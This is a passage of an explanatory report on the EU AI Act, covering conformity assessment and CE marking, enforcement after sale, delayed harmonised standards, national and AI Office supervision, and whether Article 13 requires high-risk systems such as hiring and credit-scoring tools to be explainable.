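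AI in products such as medical devices goes through the assessment that product law already requires, with the AI Act's requirements added. Under the AI Omnibus, notified bodies that already assess those products may also check the AI requirements if they meet certain conditions, but they must apply for designation under the AI Act by 28 January 2028.

Once the Ghent company is satisfied, it signs an EU declaration of conformity, adds the CE marking (in digital form, for software) and registers the program in the EU database. It can then sell in all 27 countries, and Portugal, for example, cannot insist on a Portuguese test first. The company must still translate the declaration for the authorities of each country where it sells. The CE marking records only the company's own conclusion that the program complies, though an employer who sees it may assume that an authority has approved the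 program.

### What happens after the sale

Authorities do most of their checking once a product is in use. Market surveillance authorities can monitor systems remotely, obtain a provider's documentation, data sets and source code, demand corrections and impose penalties, according to the European Commission's *Market Surveillance Authorities under the AI Act*. Anyone with grounds to suspect an infringement can complain to them.

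Suppose the Italian authority finds that the Ghent program marks down applicants who have taken parental leave. Articles 79 and 81 then prescribe these steps:

1. Italy orders the company to correct, withdraw or recall the program within 15 working days at most.
2. If the fault also affects other countries, Italy informs them and the Commission, and the company must correct the program everywhere in the EU.
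3. If the company does nothing, Italy restricts or bans the program provisionally.
4. If no other country objects within three months, and the Commission does not either, the Italian measure counts as justified and the other member states must restrict the program too. If there is an objection, the Commission decides within six months.

One authority that notices a problem can therefore protect applicants in all 27 countries. The company also faces a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. For small and mid-sized companies, the limit is the lower of the two.

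Providers must report serious incidents, including breaches of EU laws that protect fundamental rights, normally within 15 days. They can only report a breach that someone has noticed, and discrimination is harder to notice than a physical failure such as a falling lift. An applicant whom a hiring program ranks low because of parental leave gets the same rejection email as everyone else, with no sign of the reason.

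### Product safety and fundamental rights

Since 1985, the EU has regulated many products by putting short essential requirements in the law and the technical detail in standards. The introduction to CEN-CENELEC's *prEN 18286* (2025), a draft standard for AI providers, describes the AI Act as part of that product-safety system. Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius objected in 2021 that the system is poorly suited to fundamental rights, because writing AI standards involves value judgements and standards bodies have little experience with rights.

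Suppose the Ghent program shortlists 100 of 1,000 men and 85 of 1,000 women who apply for similar jobs. Two laboratories testing whether a lift can carry a given weight will agree, but whether the program discriminates depends on the reason for the gap. Under EU equality law, an employer can defend a criterion that disadvantages women if it serves a legitimate aim and is appropriate and necessary. A strength test might be lawful for hiring firefighters but not accountants, and the Ghent company cannot know when it designs the program which of them an employer will be hiring.

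If standards writers set a maximum gap between the sexes, they decide a question that belongs to courts. But if they only require providers to measure and document the gap, a provider can comply and still sell a program that discriminates. The European Commission's checklist for reviewing standards calls for reproducible tests and clear wording that leaves no room for arbitrary choices, which pushes the writers towards setting a maximum.

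The Act's defenders can reply that it adds to equality and data protection law without replacing either. A rejected applicant can still sue the employer, and the CE marking would probably be a weak defence. Applicants usually lack evidence, and the Act makes providers create documentation and logs before anyone is harmed. Article 82 also lets an authority act against a system that meets every requirement but still endangers fundamental rights.

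The defence works well for faults in the product, such as training data from a company that rarely hired women, but it is weaker for harm that depends on how an employer uses the program. The Act requires some deployers to assess the effect on fundamental rights before first use. For hiring tools, this duty covers only public bodies and companies that provide public services, so most private employers are exempt.

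### Standards and the presumption of conformity

Harmonised standards turn the essential requirements into specifications that engineers can follow. The Commission requests a standard from the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC, its electrotechnical counterpart, and their joint committee on AI, JTC 21, writes it. The Commission then reviews the standard and, if satisfied, cites it in the Official Journal. After that, authorities presume that a system that complies with the standard meets the legal requirements the standard covers, which is known as a presumption of conformity.

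Harmonised standards are voluntary, but the presumption is valuable because, as the European Commission explains, it shifts the burden of proof to the authorities. If the Ghent company follows a cited standard on data quality, an authority that doubts the data has to show what is wrong with them. If the company uses its own method instead, it has to justify that method.

The Commission requested standards in ten areas, from risk management to conformity assessment. The table shows those most relevant to a hiring tool, with their status as reported in July 2026 in Portail Qualité's *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), a data sheet from Luxembourg's standards authorities.

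| Subject | Standard | Status in July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Quality management (Article 17) | EN 18286 | Published |
| Risk management (Article 9) | prEN 18228 | Draft |
| Bias and data quality (Article 10) | prEN 18283, prEN 18284 | Draft |
| Logging (Article 12) | prEN 18229-1 | Draft |
| Transparency (Article 13) | prEN 18229-2 | Draft |
| Human oversight (Article 14) | prEN 18229-3 | Draft |
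| Cybersecurity (Article 15) | prEN 18282 | Draft |
| Conformity assessment (Article 43) | prEN 18285 | Draft |

The Commission cited EN 18286 in the Official Journal in October 2026, with effect from 14 October, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*. It is the first AI Act standard to reach that stage.

EN 18286 covers how the provider is organised, including who is responsible for what, how staff handle data and changes, and how the company deals with incidents. The Ghent company could follow it fully and still have no agreed way to show that its rankings are accurate or fair. It is also legally unclear whether the presumption extends to quality management. Article 40 attaches the presumption to the essential requirements for high-risk systems, and the European Commission described it in its 2025 request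 as covering Articles 9 to 15. Quality management is in Article 17, among the provider's other obligations. The AI Omnibus refers to a presumption for those obligations as well, so the legislators evidently think a standard can provide one, but they did not amend the sentence in Article 40 that creates it.

### Why the standards are late

The Commission first requested European standards for the Act in 2023, before the Act was final, and replaced that request in 2025. It rejected ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for AI management systems published in 2023, for Article 17 because the standard's concept of risk and overall purpose differ from the Act's. In February 2025 about a dozen officials reviewed all the European drafts and found problems with their level of detail, their scope and how they fitted together.

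CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC's Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* describes emergency measures that the standards bodies took in October 2025. A small group of experts already active in the committee, JTC 21, would finish six of the most delayed drafts. If national members approved a draft in the public enquiry, it would skip the usual final vote, and JTC 21 would deal with any comments in the next edition. The target was the last quarter of 2026. This saves months, but a standard could reach the Official Journal with faults that commenters had already pointed out, and companies that followed it would still benefit from the presumption of conformity.

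Under Article 41, the Commission can write common specifications if the standards bodies refuse a request, miss the deadline or pay too little attention to fundamental rights. These specifications give the same presumption, and a provider that does not follow them has to show that its own solution is at least equivalent. In February 2026 the Commission told the European Ombudsman that it had no plans to use this power, although the delay would seem to justify it. It preferred to support JTC 21 and perhaps fill the gaps with guidance, and would reconsider if the finished standards proved inadequate. Guidance carries no presumption, so a company that relied on it would still have to prove that it complies.

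Even if CEN and CENELEC publish the remaining standards by the end of 2026, the Ghent company will have only about eleven months to implement them before the high-risk rules apply to hiring tools in December 2027. The Commission must also review and cite each standard before that standard provides a presumption of conformity. By Digital Policy Alert's dates, EN 18286 took legal effect about three months after adoption. If the others take as long, the company will learn which standards it can rely on about eight months before the rules apply.

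### Who should write the rules?

CEN and CENELEC are private associations. If their standards determine in practice how much bias a hiring tool may have, unelected experts are making choices about rights in meetings closed to the public. Two judgments of the Court of Justice of the European Union have strengthened this objection.

The first, James Elliott Construction (2016), arose from a dispute over stone that a builder had laid under a youth centre in Dublin. The floors and walls cracked, and the Irish Supreme Court asked the Court of Justice whether it could interpret the harmonised standard for such stone. The Court of Justice held that it could, because a harmonised standard whose reference is published in the Official Journal forms part of EU law, partly because the Commission controls how such standards are developed. It also held that the presumption of conformity did not decide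 whether the stone was good enough under the contract, which suggests that a presumption under the AI Act would not settle a discrimination claim either.

In Public.Resource.Org (2024), two non-profits asked the Commission for access to four standards, mostly on toy safety, and the Commission refused because of copyright. The Court ruled that the public interest in free access to the law outweighed the standards bodies' commercial interests.

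Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that monitors corporate lobbying, tried to extend this reasoning to the drafting stage. In July 2025 it complained to the European Ombudsman that large technology companies dominated JTC 21. It wanted the Commission to publish the experts' affiliations, the minutes and the working documents, and to apply rules on balanced membership like those for its own expert groups.

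In its reply, the European Commission argued that a standard becomes part of EU law only when it is cited in the Official Journal, and that the 2024 ruling therefore does not cover drafts or minutes. It also pointed to its own supervision. Seven of its officials observe the committee, it reviews every standard before citation, and member states and the European Parliament can object afterwards. But the Commission also said it may not interfere with the technical content as long as a standard matches the legal requirements. That division of labour is sensible for a toy's paint, but in a standard on bias in hiring, the technical content is much of the policy.

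The evidence on who sits in JTC 21 is poor. The Commission cited a questionnaire from March 2025 in which civil society, public authorities, academics and independent experts made up more than half of the committee. But the Commission has no official statistics, and the committee's online platform shows only which national body appointed each expert. A headcount also does not measure influence, since a company can pay people to attend every meeting. However, an association of small businesses leads the working group responsible for EN 18286. The consumer organisation ANEC contributed to that standard from the beginning, according to CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* (2026).

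In a letter to the Commission's president, published as *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability* (European Ombudsman, 2026), the Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, noted that the Court had not decided whether the public interest could also require disclosure of agendas, minutes and lists of participants. Her decision on the complaint, dated 25 November 2026 and summarised in *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (European Ombudsman, 2026), found no maladministration. She credited the Commission with real review of the standards and efforts to involve civil society, and suggested ways to make the standards bodies more open.

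The outcome clearly favours the Commission, but the Ombudsman examined only the Commission's conduct. The Ombudsman could not rule on whether private bodies should be writing these standards at all, and only the Court of Justice can decide how far the 2024 judgment reaches.

### National authorities

Although the requirements are the same across the EU, national authorities enforce most of them. Member states had to name these authorities by 2 August 2025, but most were behind schedule a week before the deadline, according to *Who Oversees AI in the EU?*. In March 2026, the Commission's list of national contact points covered eight of the 27 countries (European Parliamentary Research Service, 2026). The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that tracks the Act's implementation, reported that as of 17 June 2026, nine countries had appointed both a market surveillance authority and a notifying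 authority, which designates notified bodies. Twelve had partly done so, and six, including Belgium, had appointed neither.

Even these counts are uncertain. The institute lists Denmark as complete, citing a law in force since August 2025. But *EU-regler for kunstig intelligens gælder men dansk klagevej mangler* (2026), an article in the Danish newspaper B.T., reported in August that year that Denmark still had no national supervisor. Both could be right if the law covers only the parts of the Act that applied when it was passed. The law firm CMS's *There are around 2,000 AI market surveillance authorities in the EU* gives a figure that is hard to reconcile with either count, and its list probably includes many bodies that supervise other products.

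Member states have also chosen different kinds of authority. According to the Future of Life Institute's overview, Italy's market surveillance authority is its cybersecurity agency, Lithuania's is the communications regulator, and Luxembourg proposes its data protection commission. Ireland divides the work among 15 existing bodies. Hungary has appointed the minister for enterprise development, an odd choice given that the Act requires these authorities to be independent. A cybersecurity agency will know how to test whether outsiders can tamper with the Ghent program, but it may have no staff who have handled a discrimination case.

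Oversight is also divided by sector. Financial supervisors oversee the AI that banks use in providing financial services, so a bank's credit model and its hiring tool can come under different authorities in the same country. This makes sense because the supervisor already knows how the bank manages risk, but two authorities can interpret the same article differently.

Contradictory rulings are probably a smaller danger than a lack of enforcement, since the safeguard procedure sends disputed measures to the Commission. But the procedure starts only when an authority finds a fault, and a country without a working authority finds none. The Commission can take a member state to court for failing to appoint an authority, but it cannot do the authority's work in the meantime.

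Late appointments of market surveillance authorities also affect the bodies that protect fundamental rights, such as equality bodies and data protection authorities. All 27 countries have named these bodies. Under Article 77, as amended by the AI Omnibus, they must now request a provider's documentation through the market surveillance authority, though they keep any direct powers they have under other laws. In a country that has not appointed one, an equality body would have nobody to ask under Article 77. This does little harm for now because the high-risk rules do not yet apply, but it will matter if the authority is still missing in December 2027.

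### What the AI Office supervises

The AI Office, part of the Commission, has supervised general-purpose models from the start. The AI Omnibus also gave it sole responsibility for two groups of AI systems: those built on a general-purpose model by the company or corporate group that made the model, and those that are, or are built into, very large online platforms and search engines. Exceptions to the first group include AI in regulated products, critical infrastructure and the administration of justice, as well as some systems of police forces, border authorities and financial institutions.

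Hiring tools with identical functions can therefore have different supervisors. If the Ghent company builds its program on another developer's language model, national authorities still supervise it. If the model's developer sells its own hiring tool, the AI Office supervises that tool. The AI Office would also supervise a ranking feature inside LinkedIn, which the Commission has designated as a very large platform. National authorities still supervise ordinary employers that use any of these tools, so a complaint about a ranking in LinkedIn may involve the AI Office for the software and a national authority for how the employer used it.

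The AI Office can inspect premises, order companies to give it access to their systems and explain them, and impose the same fines as national authorities. It can also impose daily penalties of up to 5% of average daily income or turnover until a company cooperates. A national authority that suspects a breach can ask the AI Office to act, and the Office must answer within four months. This should make enforcement more uniform for the largest suppliers than it would be under 27 separate authorities.

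It also concentrates the risk of weak enforcement in one office. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reports that the office's evaluation unit had 36 staff in July 2026. That unit works on the most advanced models, so its size is only a rough guide to the office's capacity to check hiring tools. The AI Omnibus requires "adequate resources" for the office, subject to the EU's normal budget procedure.

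### Machinery and other products

The AI Omnibus took machinery out of the common system because manufacturers faced overlapping duties under the AI Act and the Machinery Regulation. The Commission must now add requirements to the Machinery Regulation that reflect the AI Act's essential requirements and its rules on quality management, logs, monitoring after sale and incident reports. Until machinery has AI standards of its own, manufacturers can rely on those written for the AI Act.

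Software that detects people and stops a moving part before it hits them is directly subject to the AI Act when used in a lift. In a warehouse robot, it will have to meet whatever requirements the Commission adds to the Machinery Regulation. Both sets of rules are the same in every member state, so a robot maker still has a single market. But a supplier that sells the software to both industries has to follow two texts that the EU can amend separately.

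By 2 August 2027, the Commission must also identify where laws for other products, such as lifts, toys and medical devices, already protect people at least as well as the AI Act, and specify which of the Act's requirements can be limited for those products. The limits must not lower the overall level of protection. They would spare manufacturers duplicate work, but each one would make the requirements for AI depend more on the product that contains it.

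## What providers must tell deployers, and whether models must be explainable

A bank that buys a credit-scoring system knows little about it beyond what the vendor discloses. Article 13 of the AI Act sets the minimum that the vendor must disclose. Scholars disagree about whether the article also requires providers of high-risk systems to build models whose results people can explain. Some of the disagreement arises because different documents use the terms transparency, interpretability and explainability in different ways.

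### Three terms the articles leave undefined

Transparency means giving usable information about an AI system and its use to the people who need it. Interpretability is how well a person can understand a system's output or workings. Explainability is the ability to give understandable reasons for an output. A vendor can greatly improve transparency by writing a better manual, but a manual can't make a model simple enough to follow.

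Article 3 defines none of the three terms. Recital 27 comes closest to a definition. It describes transparency as developing and using AI systems in a way that "allows appropriate traceability and explainability", while making people aware that they are dealing with AI and informing deployers of a system's capabilities and limitations. The Parliament wanted this definition in an article, but it ended up in a recital, which creates no duty.

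Recital 27 makes explainability a part of transparency, and many other documents blur the two. *Evaluating Dimensions of AI Transparency*, by Genovesi, Haimerl and colleagues, compared the Act with six standards and guidelines. Almost all of them called for transparency and linked it to explainability, but they differed on what information to give and to whom. The documents used the terms so loosely that the comparison counted a definition of "explainability" or "traceability" as a definition of transparency.

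Whether an opaque model can count as transparent depends on the definition, and Schnurr (2025) reports two in *Effective Implementation of Requirements for High-Risk AI Systems Under the AI Act*. According to NIST, the US standards institute, transparency concerns what happened in a system, explainability how it reached a decision, and interpretability why it did so and what the result means to the user. Under this definition, a vendor can make an opaque model transparent by documenting it. Arrieta and colleagues, in a survey of the research, call a model transparent only if people can understand it by itself, so documentation would not make an opaque model transparent.

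International standards cover information and explanation in separate documents. ISO/IEC 12792 classifies the information that different people may need about an AI system, according to the summary in *Information technology*, from the German standards institute DIN. A provider could use this standard as a checklist. It is now also a European standard, and DIN Media sells the German edition for about €155 (*Information technology*, 2026). ISO/IEC TS 6254, a technical specification from 2025, covers methods for making the behaviour and outputs of machine learning models understandable.

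### Three ways to score a borrower

A points-based scorecard might award 60 points for a clean payment record, 40 for a steady income and 15 for two years at the same address, and approve anyone with at least 100. A loan officer who has the table can work out any score by hand and tell an applicant that the bank refused her loan because she had missed payments. But if the vendor sends the bank only the total, the officer can't explain the score. The scorecard is then not transparent to the bank, even though it is fully interpretable to the vendor.

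An ensemble of decision trees can be published in full and still be hard to understand. Suppose a system averages the default risks estimated by 500 trees, each of which applies a dozen yes-or-no tests to a loan applicant's data. Anyone can read one tree, and the vendor could publish all 500, but nobody could see from them why the average for one applicant came to 0.31. The vendor can add software that estimates how much each input raised or lowered the score. This makes the system somewhat explainable, although the estimates can misdescribe what the model did.

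A large language model that reads and grades the application will also write a paragraph of reasons if asked. That paragraph is another output of the model and need not match whatever produced the grade, even though it may make the model look like the most explainable of the three. Publishing the model's internals would not solve this problem because, as Schnurr points out, they consist of billions of numbers from which a reader can learn almost nothing.

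A vendor could meet a duty to inform with any of these models, but a duty to use interpretable models would probably rule out all except the scorecard. A duty to supply reasons would be easiest to meet with the language model if nobody checked the reasons.

### Article 13, clause by clause

The consolidated text in the European Commission's *Article 13* shows that the AI Omnibus did not change the 2024 wording. The article's first paragraph requires a system's operation to be "sufficiently transparent to enable deployers to interpret a system's output and use it appropriately".

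The transparency duty applies to a system's design and development, so a provider can't meet it through the manual alone. The word "sufficiently" ties the standard to what deployers need to do their job, and the duty covers no other audience. A credit model can therefore pass the test if loan officers can work with it, even if applicants can't understand it. Deployers must also be able to tell when to disregard a system's output, because that is part of using it appropriately.

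"Interpret" is the hardest word in the paragraph. It has two senses, and the Act does not specify which it means. Suppose the system gives an applicant a score of 0.31. In one sense, an officer can interpret the score if she knows that it is the estimated probability of default within a year, and that about 31 in 100 past applicants with similar scores did default. Doctors interpret blood tests this way without knowing the chemistry. In the other sense, which Schnurr calls interpretability in the narrow sense, she would have to know why this applicant got 0.31 and what would have changed it. Most of the dispute about opaque models is over which sense applies.

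The next sentence of Article 13(1) requires an appropriate type and degree of transparency so that providers and deployers can meet their duties under Section 3 of the same chapter. Those duties include following the instructions and overseeing the system.

Article 13(2) requires instructions for use that are concise, complete, correct and clear, as well as relevant, accessible and comprehensible to deployers. Adding detail to make the instructions complete also makes them less concise. Recital 72 helps a little by directing providers to consider the needs and foreseeable knowledge of their target deployers, so a provider may have to write more plainly for a small savings bank than for a large one with its own statisticians. The recital also lets each member state determine the language, so the provider may need to translate the same manual many times.

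Article 13(3) lists the minimum contents. The table marks which items are conditional and whether the Commission's 2021 proposal already included them.

| Content of the instructions | When the provider owes it | In the 2021 proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Provider's identity and contact details | Always | Yes |
| Intended purpose | Always | Yes |
| Accuracy and its metrics, robustness, cybersecurity, and what may affect them | Always | Yes, but without the metrics |
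| Foreseeable circumstances that may endanger health, safety or fundamental rights | Always | Yes |
| The system's technical capacity to provide information relevant to explaining its output | "Where applicable" | No |
| Performance for specific persons or groups | "When appropriate" | Yes, unconditionally |
| Input data specifications and other relevant information on the data sets | "When appropriate" | Yes |
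| Information for interpreting the output and using it appropriately | "Where applicable" | No |
| Changes the provider planned in advance | "If any" | Yes |
| Human oversight measures, including technical aids to interpreting outputs | Always | Yes |
| Hardware needs, expected lifetime, maintenance | Always | Lifetime and maintenance only |
| How to collect, store and interpret the logs | "Where relevant" | No |

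The two new items, on explaining and interpreting outputs, are both required only "where applicable". This is odd for the one on interpretation, because Article 13(1) requires every high-risk system to enable deployers to interpret its output. Perhaps the legislators had in mind outputs that deployers can interpret without guidance, such as a report from exam-monitoring software that a student has left the room. A credit score of 0.31 does need guidance, so on this reading its vendor could not use "where applicable" to leave the information out.

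Providers must always give an accuracy figure, but it can be hard to produce. A lender eventually learns which borrowers defaulted, but not whether the people it refused would have repaid. Schnurr sees a deeper problem with hiring tools, because it is unclear by what standard, and from whose point of view, a candidate was the right choice. The Ghent company could report how often its tool's rankings agreed with those of experienced recruiters, but that would measure how well the tool imitates recruiters, including any bias they have.

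Article 13 contains no exception for trade secrets, but it leaves the level of detail open, so a provider can still protect them to some extent. Schnurr accepts summaries for this reason, as long as a deployer can still draw useful conclusions from them.

### What the Parliament wanted in 2023

The Commission's 2021 version of Article 13(1) was nearly identical to the final one, except that it called deployers "users". The Parliament's position of June 2023 demanded much more. Providers would have had to use "all technical means available", in line with the generally acknowledged state of the art, to make a system's output interpretable by the provider and the user. Users were to know in general how the system worked and what data it processed, so that they could explain its decisions to the people affected. The Parliament also wanted the instructions to state how far a system could explain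 its decisions.

In the final negotiations, the legislators went back to the Commission's sentence. They kept a weaker version of the Parliament's addition to the instructions, which must describe, where applicable, the system's capacity to provide information relevant to explaining its output.

Lawmakers also softened Article 14 on human oversight. The 2021 draft required the people who oversee a system to "fully understand" its capacities and limitations, while the final text requires them to "properly understand" the relevant ones. The draft also required overseers to take into account "in particular" the system's characteristics and the available interpretation tools when interpreting outputs. The final text mentions those tools only as an example.

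The Court of Justice consults drafting history, though it gives more weight to a law's wording and purpose. The history shows fairly clearly that the legislators declined to make every available explanation technique compulsory, but not that they would let providers use none. They may only have wanted to avoid a duty that expanded whenever researchers published a new technique.

### The file, the logs and the overseer

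The technical documentation required by Article 11 covers much more than the instructions, but deployers have no right to see it. Under Annex IV, it must also cover what the system optimises for and any trade-offs the provider made between requirements, and include an assessment of the technical measures that deployers need to interpret the outputs. A provider of an opaque model therefore has to explain in writing why these measures are good enough, and an authority can later disagree.

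The file also covers accuracy for specific groups, where this applies to the system. A vendor will therefore often have these figures even if it considers it inappropriate to give them to deployers. If a credit model overestimates the risk of young borrowers, the bank that lends to them should know, and there seems to be no good reason to give the information only to an authority.

Article 12 requires systems to record events automatically, so that providers and deployers can spot risks and monitor how the system works. For most uses it does not list what to record, and it never requires a record of the reasons for an output. A log of scores, times and model versions could comply. It would help reconstruct what happened, but an officer could not use it to explain a refusal unless it also included the applicant's inputs. Deployers must keep the logs they control for at least six months, while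 banks keep them with the records that financial services law requires.

Article 14 requires the provider to design a system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, they must be able to understand the system's limits, notice when something goes wrong, interpret the output correctly, and disregard or reverse it. They must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's answer too readily. The provider can build oversight measures into the product, such as a screen that prompts the user to get a second opinion, or specify measures that the deployer must carry out.

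Article 26 makes the instructions binding in practice, because deployers must take measures to follow them. Deployers must also assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and monitor the system on the basis of the instructions. If a vendor writes that an officer must personally review every score between 0.2 and 0.4, the bank needs enough officers to do so. Vendors may be tempted to exploit this by warning against relying on the score at all, so that the bank is responsible for the outcome. Such a warning would be hard to reconcile with the duty to design a system that deployers can use appropriately, but a bank might learn this only in a dispute.

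### Information from suppliers

The vendor may not know all the answers either. If the Ghent company buys a component that extracts skills from CVs, it needs to know how often the component misreads foreign diplomas. Article 25(4) requires the company and its supplier to agree in writing what information, technical access and other help the supplier will give so that the company can meet its own obligations. This duty does not apply to suppliers who publish components under a free and open-source licence, unless the component is a general-purpose AI model. A company that uses a free and open-source library may therefore have to investigate the library's faults alone.

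Article 53 separately requires developers of general-purpose models to give companies that build on those models enough documentation to understand the models' capabilities and limitations and to comply with the Act. Annex XII sets the minimum contents, which include the tasks the model can perform, its architecture and number of parameters, the format and maximum size of inputs and outputs, and information on the training data. Developers of free and open-source models are exempt unless the model poses systemic risk.

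Annex XII does not cover why a model gives a particular answer. A company that builds a credit tool on a language model would receive a description of the model but would still have to work out how a loan officer can interpret a credit grade. The general duty to enable compliance could justify asking for more information. But model developers can invoke trade secrets, and they often cannot trace the reasons for an answer themselves.

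Technical standards will not fill this gap soon. As of October 2026, the Commission had not requested any for general-purpose models, according to the European Parliament's research service. The Commission instead refers developers to a voluntary code of practice, which does not carry the presumption of conformity that a harmonised standard gives.

### Instructions for a credit-scoring system

A vendor of a credit model for consumer loans might write instructions along the following lines. The system and all the figures are invented.

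- **Purpose.** The system estimates the probability that a private applicant will default within 12 months on a loan of up to €20,000. Do not use it for mortgages, business loans or screening tenants.
- **Accuracy.** Given one borrower who defaulted and one who did not, the system assigned the higher risk to the right one in 78% of test pairs. It is less accurate for people with under a year of credit history, and may underestimate risk in a recession.
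- **Groups.** For applicants under 25, the average estimate was 0.12 and the actual default rate was 0.09. Results by sex are in an annex.
- **Data.** The system needs 14 inputs, in the formats listed. The vendor trained it on loans that Belgian, Dutch and German banks granted between 2018 and 2024. It has not tested the system on borrowers elsewhere.
- **Interpretation.** A score of 0.31 means that about 31 in 100 similar applicants defaulted. It does not mean that this applicant is unreliable. Past missed payments and the ratio of debt to income usually affect the score most.
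- **Oversight.** An officer must review every proposed refusal and may overrule it. The system does not consider illness, parental leave or other temporary reasons for a low income.
- **Logs and maintenance.** Each record contains the inputs, score and model version. Compare scores with actual defaults every six months, and report large differences to the vendor.

The entry on data shows a limit of the single market. The vendor may sell this system in Greece on the same terms as in Belgium, but a Greek bank has little reason to trust the accuracy figures until it has tested the system on its own borrowers. Article 26 makes the bank responsible for the relevance of the input data it controls, but relevant input data doesn't correct a model trained on other countries' borrowers.

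Schnurr suggests basing instructions on model cards, short standard descriptions of a model's uses, limits, data and test results that many developers already publish. Model cards usually say little about risks and cover only the model, so a vendor would have to describe the risks and the processing around the model as well. An officer needs to know, for example, if the system caps scores or replaces missing answers with averages. Schnurr also recommends listing the changes in each new version, because a bank used to the old version's scores may misread the new ones.

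If the system also produces reasons for individual scores, the instructions should cover how far a deployer can rely on them. *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2026) proposes attaching such guidance to each explanation. In one example, a refused applicant is advised to open a savings account and build up at least 100 Deutschmarks (the data are old). The card warns that the advice holds only as long as the applicant does not open a current account, and that a new job could also change the outcome, which few people would guess from the advice alone.

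### Must a high-risk model be explainable?

The credit vendor's instructions describe the model's general behaviour but give no reasons for any individual score. Researchers disagree about whether that is enough. Nannini, in *Habemus a Right to an Explanation*, reads the Act as requiring providers to ensure explanations of both a system's operation and its individual outputs. Schnurr reports that in 2023 Panigutti and colleagues, most of them researchers at the Commission's Joint Research Centre, found no duty to use explanation techniques and argued that the Act relies mainly on documentation, information about the system and human oversight.

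Panigutti and colleagues analysed the 2021 proposal. Schnurr checked their conclusion against the adopted text in 2025 and broadly agreed. In his view, information about a system's characteristics, limits and risks can generally make its outputs interpretable enough, and only some severe risks call for an interpretable model or an explanation tool. He wrote for CERRE, a think tank, in a project supported by two telecoms regulators and by Amazon and Microsoft, which would benefit from a lenient reading.

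One argument that the Act requires explainability rests on the structure of Article 13, which sets out a duty to design a transparent system before a separate duty to write instructions. If good instructions were always enough, the design duty would add very little. The unconditional item on human oversight also refers to technical measures "put in place" to help deployers interpret outputs, which suggests that every system has some. Under recital 72, deployers should also understand how the system works, which goes beyond knowing what its scores mean.

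These arguments show that a provider has duties when designing a system, but not that the system must give reasons for its outputs. The provider can design it to produce probabilities that match actual default rates, or to warn the officer when an applicant is unlike anyone in the training data. Both features help a deployer interpret an output without giving reasons for it. Engineers often treat explanation tools as the natural answer. The appliedAI Institute's *Transparency and Provision of Information* links these tools directly to the items on explaining and interpreting outputs. It presents them as practices that can help with compliance, but does not claim that the law requires them.

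The text gives more support to Panigutti and colleagues. The words "sufficiently" and "appropriate type and degree" suit a standard that varies with the system. The instructions must describe the system's capacity to provide information for explaining its output only "where applicable", which suggests that some lawful high-risk systems have no such capacity. The Parliament had also proposed stricter wording, which the legislators did not adopt.

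The reference to Section 3 in Article 13(1) supports the same reading. Deployers' duties in that section include oversight, monitoring and keeping logs, but not explaining decisions to the people affected. The right to an explanation is in Article 86, in a different chapter. The Parliament's version expressly linked transparency to its proposed right to an explanation, but the final text does not. A bank may therefore have to give a borrower an explanation under Article 86 without a clear right under Article 13 to the material it needs from the provider. A careful bank will ask for that material in the purchase contract.

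Accuracy is also a policy argument for allowing opaque models. Article 15 requires appropriate accuracy, and Schnurr expects simpler models to be less accurate, especially with text, images or video. The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin disputes that interpretability generally reduces accuracy and wants only interpretable models used for high-stakes decisions. Her position is fairly attractive for a credit model with 14 inputs, since interpretable models can do well on data in tables, but it is much harder to apply to a system that reads medical scans.

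The Act does not seem to require an explainable model or an explanation tool in every high-risk system. Good documentation may still not be enough, because the provider has to enable people to interpret and oversee the particular system. How much help they need depends largely on whether they can check the system's answer in another way.

When a system matches a face on camera to a photograph in a database, an officer can check the match by comparing the two pictures. Article 14(5) generally requires two competent people to confirm such a match before anyone acts on it. They do not need to know which facial features the model relied on, although seeing its confidence level would help.

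A loan officer cannot tell by looking at an applicant whether he will default next year. If she knows that he has just returned from parental leave, she may want to overrule a low rating. To do that sensibly, she needs to know whether the model used last year's income and how much weight it gave to income. The invented instructions above would partly help, because they list the main inputs and warn about temporary drops in income. But they describe the model's usual behaviour, and this low rating might come from something else. Without knowing the reason, she would either overrule a sound warning or approve the refusal because she has no basis for questioning it.

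So an opaque credit model with only a general manual is harder to defend under the Act than an opaque face matcher. An authority could reasonably find that it fails Articles 13 and 14 together, even though neither article mentions a duty to explain each score. Schnurr suggests giving the overseer a measure of uncertainty where reasons are unavailable. If the officer saw a range of 0.10 to 0.60 around the score, she would know to use her own judgement, but a measure of uncertainty would not help her with a confident score based on the wrong income.

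### Do the guidelines or the draft standard settle it?

The Commission has not answered the question in its guidelines on high-risk systems. Its *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (2026) cover only whether a system is high-risk, and leave the requirements and the duties of providers and deployers to later guidelines. The Commission's programme for 2026, which EOC's *Supporting the implementation of the AI Act with clear guidelines* reproduces on a Cypriot site, included separate guidelines on both subjects. The Commission's guidelines will not bind courts, but national authorities are likely to follow them.

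The draft standard on transparency is prEN 18229-2, but older material may use that number for a different subject. DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* still describes part 2 as covering accuracy and robustness, and an earlier list from Portail Qualité puts transparency in part 1, with logging and human oversight. In March 2026, Serbia's standards institute (ISS) registered transparency and human oversight together as part 3, in its *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026). A consultant's note from 2025 that recommends following prEN 18229-2 is therefore probably referring to the draft on accuracy.

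The abstract in StandICT.eu's *AI trustworthiness framework* describes the current part 2 as terminology, concepts, requirements and guidance for the transparency of AI systems, and states no position on opaque models. Part 2 could at least supply the definitions that the Act lacks. But because it is not specific to any sector, it is unlikely to settle whether a credit score needs reasons when a face match does not. Schnurr argues for guidelines or standards for each area of use for this reason, with an analysis of whether explanation methods work there and how much they reduce accuracy.

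The draft part on human oversight may matter as much, since how transparent a system has to be depends largely on what an overseer needs to see. It was open for public comment until 7 October 2026, according to DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026). If the final text requires overseers to see the main factors behind an individual score, vendors of opaque credit models who want the presumption of conformity will have to add an explanation tool, whatever the transparency standard requires. Otherwise, each vendor will decide in its own conformity assessment whether a manual is enough, and an authority may not test that judgement until after December 2027.

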